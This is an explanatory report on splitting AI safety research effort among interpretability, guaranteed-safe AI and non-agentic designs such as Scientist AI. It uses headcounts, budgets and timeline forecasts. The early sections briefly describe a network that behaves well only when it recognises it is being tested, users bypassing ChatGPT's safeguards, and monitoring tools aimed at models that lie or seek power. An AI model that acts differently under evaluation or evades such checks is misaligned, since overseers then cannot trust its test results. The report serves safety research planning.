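# How to divide research effort between interpretability, guaranteed-safe AI and non-agentic AI designs

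## The choice and the three research agendas

AI safety research looks for methods that keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including a permanent loss of human control over them. Money and skilled researchers are limited, and nobody knows how soon a method will have to work. Funders and researchers have to choose between approaches anyway, and much of the choice concerns three research agendas.

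Interpretability researchers examine the internal workings of trained neural networks to find out what they compute. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which no output or action of an AI takes effect without a checkable proof, or a quantified bound, that it meets a safety specification. A non-agentic AI predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own through action. Interpretability researchers study the networks that companies already build, while people working on the other two agendas want engineers to build something different. Dividing effort between the agendas involves a real tradeoff, because a mathematician who spends the next five years on safety proofs can't spend those years studying the insides of language models.

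### Why builders cannot read their own networks

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by another number called a weight, adds up the results and, after a simple adjustment, passes the sum on. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1 gets a sum of 4. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights, and no programmer picks them. They start out random. A training program compares the network's output with a target, such as the actual next word of a text, and nudges each weight in the direction that brings the output closer to the target. After enough repetitions, the network produces fluent prose or working code.

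The owner of a language model can read all of its weights but can't tell what they mean. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Looking at single neurons helped less than researchers had hoped. In the language models that Anthropic first examined, a few neurons matched a recognisable word or concept, but most responded to a mixture of them. Amodei attributes this to overlap between concepts, which lets a network represent more of them than it has neurons.

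Without a translation, developers have to judge a network by its behaviour, which is weak evidence of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed testing, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A network that had learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them would be worse, because its test results would look just like those of a safe network.

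### What each agenda studies

Interpretability researchers look inside a network for patterns that correspond to concepts, and for the steps that combine those patterns into an answer. Amodei describes success as a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup with a high probability of exposing a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as flaws that let users bypass safeguards. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have interpretability teams, and some startups, nonprofits and academics work on it too. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team, which had mainly pursued a full understanding of networks, now leans towards work likely to help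 either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may catch less. Success in interpretability can therefore mean either a complete and reliable checkup or a set of partial tools that catch some problems, and a funder should ask which of these an applicant has in mind.

David Dalrymple and colleagues divide guaranteed-safe AI into three parts. A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. A world model describes mathematically how the environment responds to actions. A verifier checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification, according to the world model. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure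 to disease. If the approach succeeds, people could trust an AI with dangerous work because it has a certificate that an outsider can audit, much as regulators treat aircraft or nuclear plants. Other proponents include Max Tegmark at MIT, Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The largest public effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which now builds verification tools and applies them first to cybersecurity.

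The best-developed non-agentic design is Scientist AI, which Bengio and others are developing at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that forms theories to explain its data and gives the probability that a statement is true. Companies train today's chatbots partly to imitate people and partly to earn approval, and Bengio argues that both kinds of training can leave a network with goals nobody chose. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the alternative as "disinterested", meaning that training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for a working version, as a research tool for human scientists, as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AIs, and as an aid to building more capable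 AI safely. The term "non-agentic" applies to the core of the design but not necessarily to systems built on it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said the next step after the guardrail is an agent built from the same predictor.

These agendas overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues count some of Bengio's work as guaranteed-safe AI, and Bengio is one of their co-authors.

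### Why two of the agendas look like hedges

In this report, a "design-level hedge" is research on a safer kind of system, funded in case nobody comes to understand existing networks well enough in time. Guaranteed-safe AI and non-agentic designs are both hedges of this kind.

In April 2025, Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts hold, the powerful AI will arrive roughly three to nine years before the means to diagnose it. Amodei did set Anthropic a nearer goal, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he stressed that partial progress helps. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a prudent funder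 would want other safety research to cover it.

A hedge can fill the gap only if it works without the missing understanding. On paper both designs do, because neither requires anyone to read the agent's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that checking a mathematical proof takes little computation and doesn't depend on trusting whoever produced it, so people could require even an unreadable AI to supply a proof with each action it recommends. In the guardrail version of Scientist AI, a separate predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

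The independence is only partial, though. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves count on interpretability to help turn what networks have learned into code that people can verify. A hedge can also come too late. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports critics' objection that this may happen to Scientist AI because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match.

The more general case for spreading effort predates these designs. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, noted that safety researchers disagree about how closely future AI will resemble today's. Those who expect a close resemblance tend to study current systems, while the others have more reason to work on theory or alternative designs. Krakovna argued that since nobody can settle this disagreement in advance, a project is worth including if it covers an assumption that other projects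 neglect. Dalrymple and colleagues call for an "anytime" portfolio on similar grounds, so that the best available protection is ready whenever dangerous capabilities appear. Bengio and colleagues want short-term and long-term work to run in parallel for the same reason, though Bengio is an author of both papers, so the two recommendations are not fully independent. The portfolio argument is convincing, but it is equally compatible with giving the hedges 5% of the budget and with giving them 50%.

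Some researchers reject the label. Tegmark and Omohundro, in their subtitle, call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability). They reason that a hostile and highly capable AI will very likely find any weakness, so people can be confident only if they have a proof that there is none. No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They see interpretability as one of the tools for reaching provable safety, not as a main plan that their own work backs up. Their argument depends heavily on the world model, because a proof covers only the dangers that the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues claim more modestly that their approach "may be necessary" given the limits of testing and interpretability.

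Bengio's reasons are different. He told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI is close to current designs, would not take a decade, and could be more capable than today's models because it reasons in a more structured way. He also said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him. Wiblin objected that raising the chance of a good outcome by 40 percentage points is worth four times as much as a further cut in risk from 10% to zero. Bengio replied that on a logarithmic scale the cut to zero is infinitely better.

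That exchange comes closer to describing the disagreement than the word "hedge" does. A funder who values every percentage point of risk reduction equally will back whatever reduces risk most per dollar, which may well be partial tools. A funder who will accept only a minute risk has to care about guarantees, because a check that catches most problems still misses some. Both need to estimate how likely each agenda is to work in time and how much extra money or labour would change that likelihood.

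### Four terms for comparing the agendas

Marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of money or work, given present spending. A second cook in a busy restaurant kitchen may nearly double the number of meals, while a tenth mostly gets in the way, even though cooking is as important as before. Similarly, a research agenda can be vital and still be a poor place to spend the next dollar.

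Lead time is the time from starting a line of research to having a method that developers can use. Some research, though not all, is like growing an apple tree. The first apples take years, and doubling the gardener's wages does not halve the wait.

The deadline is the date by which a safety method must be in use because AI has become capable enough to cause catastrophe without it. That date depends on AI progress, so researchers can only guess at it, and a method that is nearly finished by then may still fail to prevent catastrophe.

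An agenda is neglected to the extent that it receives less effort than it could use well. A clinic with one doctor for five thousand patients is neglected, but an unstaffed clinic in a town where nobody lives is not, because a doctor there would have nothing to do. When one agenda has far fewer people than another, it is easy to forget to consider how many more each could use well.

### Who decides, and in what order

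Four kinds of decision-maker face this choice, and they do not control the same things.

A foundation can fund any of the agendas and split its money among them as finely as it likes. It usually has no frontier models of its own, and it depends on capable people applying.

A government can fund work that no company would profit from, and it can write rules that require safety evidence. ARIA is the clearest case of a government funder changing its plans. Its Safeguarded AI programme had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for its verification work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. Many of the abilities the team was meant to develop seemed likely to appear soon without it, so ARIA cancelled the team's selection shortly before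 applications closed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann records that £18 million moved to verification tools as a result. She adds that the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on requiring such checks had become less likely.

An AI company has the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, but it also has competitors. Bengio thinks attention is the scarcest resource inside the leading companies, because competition keeps everyone working on small improvements to the current approach. Wiblin suggested to him that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind if the approach failed, while a company that is already losing has more reason to take the risk.

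The portfolio argument applies to the field as a whole. An individual researcher has one career and cannot diversify it much, so skills matter more to that person's choice of agenda. Amodei, for instance, singles out neuroscientists as people who could move into interpretability. A specialist in formal proof would probably do more good elsewhere.

All four can work through the choice in the same order, because the later steps need estimates from the earlier ones:

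1. Count the money and people that each agenda has now. Marginal return depends on this.
2. Set a deadline, as a range of dates with probabilities, and compare it with each agenda's lead time.
3. Judge what interpretability, guaranteed-safe AI and non-agentic designs can each deliver, on the evidence so far.
4. Forecast how much of the research AI itself will do. ARIA's change of plan shows how much can turn on this.
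5. Check where progress in one agenda helps another, and where a single cause could sink several at once.
6. Decide which agenda is most neglected.
7. Compute a split for the whole field, then work out what it implies for one grant, one team or one career.
8. Release money for exploratory work in stages, with the conditions for stopping agreed in advance.

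## Count the money and people in each agenda

No official register of AI safety research exists, so funders have to rely on estimates by individuals and small research groups for the number of people working on each agenda. These estimates vary widely. One count from late 2025 puts interpretability at 122 people, and another implies between 384 and 934. Most of the gap comes from decisions about whom to count, so a reader who knows those decisions can correct for much of it.

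The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time. A professor who spends two days of a five-day week on interpretability counts as 0.4 FTE, and two students who each spend half their time on it count as 1 FTE together. FTEs are more accurate than a headcount because many researchers, especially in universities, work on several things at once.

### Counting people by agenda

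Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. It sorts papers and forum posts into about 70 agendas and gives a guess of the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on most of them. The guesses are 10–100 FTEs for guaranteed-safe AI and 1–10 for Scientist AI.

Interpretability is split into 14 entries with no stated total, but their ranges add up to 384–934. The largest entry is reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's algorithms in full, at 100–200. Sparse coding, which splits a network's activity into separate concepts, gets 50–100, as does monitoring particular concepts. Activation engineering, which alters the activity to change the output, gets 20–100. The smallest entry, on what AI can borrow from human learning, gets 4.

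That sum probably counts some people twice. The entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60, so one of them looks like a duplicate. Without it the total is 354–874. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also appears in five of the 14 entries. That wouldn't inflate the total if each entry included only a fifth of Nanda's time, but the writers spent about two hours on each entry, and estimates made that quickly are unlikely to split people's time between entries.

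Which entries belong in the count is also debatable. A strict count might leave out the human-learning entry and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Removing the duplicate as well leaves 320–810. A broader count could instead include work that Arb files elsewhere, such as training AI to explain other systems or its own workings, which would add 17–50.

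Adding the low ends together and the high ends together gives a wide range. The wide range is safer because the same team made all 14 estimates in the same way, and people who guess high on one entry probably guess high on the rest. If the 14 errors were independent, some would cancel, and the half-width of the total would be the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, which is about 87. The range would then shrink to roughly 570–750, around a midpoint of 659.

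Arb Research's writers describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly everything their review covers, and they used only public information. They asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts closest to their own expertise. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, pointed out that three papers in that entry had invented titles, though the links led to real work. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles. The errors suggest that checking was uneven, though they don't make the FTE figures wrong. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the review and also funds much of the research in it.

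### Counting people by employer

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts by organisation instead, giving every technical AI safety organisation McAleese found a category and a number of FTEs. The active organisations have 604 FTEs in total. Ten organisations are listed under interpretability, with 122 FTEs. Anthropic has 40 of these and Goodfire, an interpretability startup, has 29, so two employers account for more than half. The only organisation under "provably safe AI" is ARIA, the UK agency behind Safeguarded AI, with 1 FTE. LawZero, with 10 FTEs, is in a miscellaneous category.

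McAleese estimated each number by looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then making an "intuitive guess". One commenter believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 in the table. Another noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since a 2022 count, and asked whether the current ones might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that some of the rise came from adding organisations and some from a simpler model, which gives each organisation its present size for every year since it was founded. The simpler model doesn't affect the 2025 figure, so the commenter's correction is probably too large, though the figure does seem too low. Even the full correction would raise 122 only to 183–244, well below Arb's low end.

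Universities probably explain much of the rest. McAleese includes some academic groups, but Arb lists academic groups as funders or hosts in many of its interpretability entries, and most people in those groups don't work for self-described safety organisations.

### Counting papers

Conference papers support that explanation. A July 2026 project used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, then sorted those into 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers (28%).

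The same project searched the papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. For 2026, it found such links in 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text it could retrieve. The search misses perhaps a tenth of the links, but a list of safety organisations would still leave out the people behind most of these papers.

Paper counts are a poor measure of guaranteed-safe AI and non-agentic designs, though, because none of the 17 subjects corresponds to either. A paper on either could be among the 27 on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) or the 199 on safeguards, or the model could have classified it as not about safety. So the lack of a category doesn't mean there were no papers, and these data can't give a ratio between the three agendas. The figures for 2026 also leave out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. Even for interpretability,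 conference papers are only part of the output, since company teams and independent researchers publish a lot of their work online without submitting it anywhere.

### Where headcounts go wrong

The 1 FTE for guaranteed-safe AI is the most misleading number in these datasets, because ARIA is a grant-maker and nearly everyone who does its research works somewhere else. On the programme's pages, Ammann lists 22 funded theory projects at places such as Edinburgh, Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn, and six teams of economists, lawyers and philosophers who study how society should govern the technology. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine more teams that were to try the methods on real applications. That makes 37 projects, not counting anyone who builds the software.

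The programme's budgets allow a rough check. ARIA's 2024 call for theory proposals offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, which would pay for 35 FTEs at an illustrative cost of £100,000 per researcher per year. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Safeguarded AI* lists £14.2 million for three to six teams building software tools and interfaces over 27 to 30 months. That is about £6 million a year, or 60 more FTEs. If both ran at once on full budgets, they would support about 95 people, or nearer 50 at £200,000 each. Both totals fall within Arb's range of 10–100.

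Giving each organisation a single label both overcounts and undercounts interpretability staff. McAleese assigns all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs to interpretability, although only one of the 13 safety teams Arb Research names there is called Interpretability. Google DeepMind's 30 FTEs and OpenAI's 15 all go to other categories, although both companies have interpretability teams. These errors partly cancel, but only by luck. The 5 FTEs in Tegmark's group also count as interpretability, although Tegmark argues for provable safety.

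Some work belongs to two agendas. Both headcounts list Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure forms in networks during training, as an interpretability group, but ARIA (2026) records a £186,017 grant to Timaeus from the Safeguarded AI programme. Counting people by employer and money by funder would therefore put Timaeus in one agenda and its grant in another. LawZero poses a similar problem because Arb lists it under guaranteed-safe AI but gives Scientist AI a separate entry. The simplest remedy is to assign each person-year to one agenda, or half to each of two, and divide the money the same way.

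Work on formal methods is harder to count. Researchers in this field prove mathematically that software or hardware behaves as intended, and much of guaranteed-safe AI depends on their work. Arb found many of its papers by searching titles and abstracts for "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". ARIA funds a theory project titled "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics", and a paper on that subject could easily contain none of these phrases. Counting everyone in the field would be just as wrong, because most of them check chips, compilers or aircraft software and have never worked on AI. A sensible compromise is to include people only if their grant or stated aim concerns AI, and to count the larger pool of people with the skills separately. A funder deciding whether an agenda could absorb more money will want both numbers.

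Headcounts also go out of date. McAleese had LawZero at 10 FTEs in September 2025, and Arb put Scientist AI at 1–10 two months later. By July 2026 LawZero had roughly 40 staff, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. That figure includes managers and fundraisers, so it overstates the number of researchers somewhat. Updating McAleese's count with the growth rate of the whole field, which he estimates at 21% a year, would have given only 12 people in July. The field's average works tolerably for interpretability, which has dozens of employers, but the growth of an agenda with one main employer depends on when that employer decides to hire. Patriquin reports that LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually.

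### Pledged, awarded and spent

Budget figures are less exact than they look, because people use "funding" to mean money pledged, awarded or spent. A pledge is a promise or the most a funder will give. Awarded money has a named recipient and an agreement behind it. Spent money has already paid for things such as salaries and computers. Pledged money can take years to be spent, and some never is.

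The £59 million behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI, for example, is a budget for the whole programme. ARIA first offered £18 million as a single grant for machine-learning research (ARIA, 2025), but that money later went to verification tools. Anyone who included the grant in a count of awards in the summer of 2025 would have counted an award that ARIA never made.

ARIA's lists of awards give firmer figures. ARIA (2025) records £994,424 to the company Zeroth Research for 15 months and £99,975 to the Manufacturing Technology Centre for three months, or about £800,000 and £400,000 a year. The first grant is ten times the size of the second, but its yearly rate is only about twice as high. The six-month grant to Timaeus runs at about £370,000 a year. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, is the place to start for money already spent.

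LawZero's funding shows how fast a total can change. Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) dates its incorporation to May 2025. LawZero launched publicly in June with US$30 million. By August it had raised more than US$35 million, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). That total included a Gates Foundation grant of undisclosed size. The US$5 million difference between the totals may not equal the Gates grant, because other donors may have given in the same months.

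Early in 2026 the Canadian government signalled its support for LawZero. LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was asking for, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. In September, Canada and Germany announced a joint commitment. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) wrote "up to" C$300 million in its press release, so that is the maximum. At an illustrative rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar, the full amount would be about US$214 million, or six times everything LawZero had raised by August 2025.

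Even if all the committed money arrives, LawZero won't spend it only on researchers. Riehl reports that the plans include an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Computing is expensive, so LawZero's budget could grow sixfold while its staff grows much less. To compare the commitment with a grant like Zeroth's, a funder would also need to know how many years the two governments will take to pay it.

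The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, also makes grants. In the first round of its Alignment Project, it awarded £27 million to 60 research teams, an average of £450,000 each (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). LawZero's Scientist AI is among the 60. The projects range from learning theory to economics, and most of the money can't be assigned to any of the three agendas without reading the projects one by one. McAleese's headcount lists the institute as 50 FTEs working on evaluations and leaves out everyone its grants support. Joint schemes can also be counted twice. Government of Canada (2025) announced a partnership with the UK to invest in alignment research, and a contribution like this can easily appear in both countries' totals.

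### Philanthropists, investors and AI companies

Coefficient Giving is probably the most important philanthropic funder. The conference papers acknowledge it 120 times under its old name, and the next philanthropic fund 10 times. Arb Research lists it as a funder of guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI and six of the 14 interpretability entries, but chose not to collect amounts. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for about US$40 million of technical safety research, including interpretability among many subjects. That pledge was for the whole field, so it doesn't show how much each agenda received. Finding those amounts requires labelling each published grant by agenda, using the same rules as for people.

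Interpretability also attracts investors, which the hedges have hardly done so far. Goodfire announced raising US$50 million in April 2025 and another US$150 million in February 2026. Investors expect the company to sell something, so part of this money will pay for product engineers and sales staff, and part may stay in the bank for years. At an illustrative US$500,000 a year for each of the 29 people in McAleese's table, Goodfire would need about US$15 million a year, and US$200 million would last more than 13 years. No investor plans for money to last that long, so the company must intend to hire quickly, buy a lot of computing, or both. The amount raised is therefore a poor guide to what Goodfire spends on research today.

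The largest gap in these counts is the work done inside AI companies. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of employees at each of five leading companies, and less than 1% at one of them. It also puts Google DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing for its Gemini models. Neither estimate includes a separate figure for interpretability.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose that McAleese's 40 FTEs at Anthropic all work on interpretability and that each costs an illustrative US$1 million a year in pay and overheads. The team would cost US$40 million a year, excluding computing, which is more than LawZero's donors had given in total by August 2025. If only half of the 40 work on interpretability, the figure is US$20 million a year. Counting only public grants would leave out all of this spending and make interpretability look much smaller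 than it is.

### Ranges to work with

For late 2026, reasonable working ranges are 300–900 FTEs for interpretability, 50–150 for guaranteed-safe AI and 30–60 for non-agentic designs. The interpretability range runs from the strict version of Arb's sum to the full one, rounded. For guaranteed-safe AI, the low end is what ARIA's budgets could support at the higher cost per researcher, and the high end leaves room for groups that ARIA doesn't fund. The range for non-agentic designs depends almost entirely on LawZero and allows for some staff who aren't researchers and some hiring since July.

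These are judgements, and a funder could improve on them in a week by writing to the 20 or so largest employers. But they are enough to show that interpretability has at least twice as many people as guaranteed-safe AI, and perhaps many times more. Whether the smaller agendas are neglected depends on how much more money and how many more people each could use well.

| Agenda | Measure | Figure | Date |
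|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | FTEs, sum of 14 entries (Arb Research) | 384–934 | November 2025 |
| Interpretability | FTEs at ten organisations (McAleese) | 122 | September 2025 |
| Interpretability | Papers at three conferences | 657 of 2,328 on safety | 2019 to mid-2026 |
| Interpretability | Goodfire's capital, raised | US$200 million | April 2025 and February 2026 |
| Interpretability | Working range, FTEs | 300–900 | Late 2026 |
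| Guaranteed-safe AI | FTEs (Arb Research) | 10–100 | November 2025 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | FTEs, with ARIA as the only entry (McAleese) | 1 | September 2025 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Safeguarded AI, whole budget (Ammann) | £59 million | May 2026 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Working range, FTEs | 50–150 | Late 2026 |
| Non-agentic designs | FTEs on Scientist AI (Arb Research) | 1–10 | November 2025 |
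| Non-agentic designs | FTEs at LawZero (McAleese) | 10 | September 2025 |
| Non-agentic designs | All staff at LawZero (Patriquin) | About 40 | July 2026 |
| Non-agentic designs | LawZero, raised (Hemmadi) | More than US$35 million | August 2025 |
| Non-agentic designs | LawZero, pledged (LawZero) | Up to C$300 million | September 2026 |
| Non-agentic designs | Working range, FTEs | 30–60 | Late 2026 |
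| Alignment research of all kinds | UK AI Security Institute, awarded (Griffin) | £27 million | March 2026 |

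## Set the deadline and compare it with each agenda's lead time

A funder can estimate how likely each agenda is to produce something usable in time by assigning probabilities to a few possible deadline years. The evidence for those probabilities consists of measurements of current AI, forecasts, and companies' own targets. None of it is directly about the deadline, so the funder has to infer what each piece implies about the date.

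### What the task measurements cover

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the most widely used measurements. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the human time. The AI's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

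If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach a working month around September 2027. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. AI would reach a working year of 2,000 hours about a year later.

An AI with a one-month horizon could not necessarily do a month of anybody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks used to measure horizons as self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. The people who set the times were new to each task, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. METR also expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Judgement seems to be one of the weaker areas. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon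 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Critics have found several problems with the numbers, and it helps to convert each one into months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

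The gap between benchmarks and real work matters more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmarks by just over five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be longer.

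Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth was easy to achieve, which is a reason not to treat the curve as a law.

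### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly estimates when AI will reach certain milestones, and its estimates have changed a lot in a year. One milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported only slightly shorter timelines.

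A larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They roughly define this as AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

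Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November.

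A funder has reason to be cautious about deferring to this forecast. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The evidence behind the change is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. There is little independent confirmation either. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it starts from the same METR assessment, so a funder should not count it as separate evidence.

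METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a later date, using 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's model had 33. It dates from February, before the evidence about Anthropic, so its date deserves less weight now. Its criticism of the larger model is still useful. Changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the larger model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted that people disagree strongly about this parameter and that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

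Recent track records favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters of world events, AI researchers and the public all expected less progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that developments they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

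### What companies have promised

OpenAI has the most specific target. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. However, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

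In late 2025, Arb Research collected the dates that company leaders had given for fully automated AI research. The dates were mid-2027 for Anthropic, 2028 to 2035 for Google DeepMind and March 2028 for OpenAI. xAI's leaders instead predicted superintelligence by 2030, and Meta's gave no date.

These dates are targets or public statements by people who are raising money and recruiting, and they depend on each company's own definition of success. Todd's rule offers a rough correction, which is to multiply the predicted wait by one to three. OpenAI's date was 18 months away when it published the September update, so the rule gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031. Todd derived the rule from much shorter predictions, so the later end of the range is quite uncertain.

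### From a milestone to a deadline

The deadline could fall before or after an automated researcher arrives, since its arrival is not itself a catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues think that using a misaligned superhuman researcher to build its own successors would put people in an extremely bad position. A funder who agrees needs a safety method in use by the time such a system exists. Someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI can do nearly all expert work would choose a later milestone. Either choice is defensible, but the funder should write down which event sets the deadline before estimating its date, because two people who agree on every forecast could otherwise have different deadlines in mind without noticing.

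Suppose a funder considers three possible deadlines, 2028, 2031 and 2036, each standing for the years around it. Illustrative chances of 30%, 40% and 30% would suit someone who gives a lot of weight to the gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance in real work. Chances of 60%, 30% and 10% are closer to the forecasts of late 2026, and someone who fully accepted the AI Futures Project's view would go above 60% for the first date. The second set seems the better starting point if nobody slows AI down. But dropping the later dates would be unwise, because the same few forecasters changed their views substantially within three months.

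### The parts of lead time

An agenda's lead time is the time it needs for research, engineering and adoption. Research ends when someone shows that a method works on a small or simplified case. Engineering then has to make it work on systems as large as those companies sell, at a cost and speed the companies can accept. Adoption is complete when developers rely on the method.

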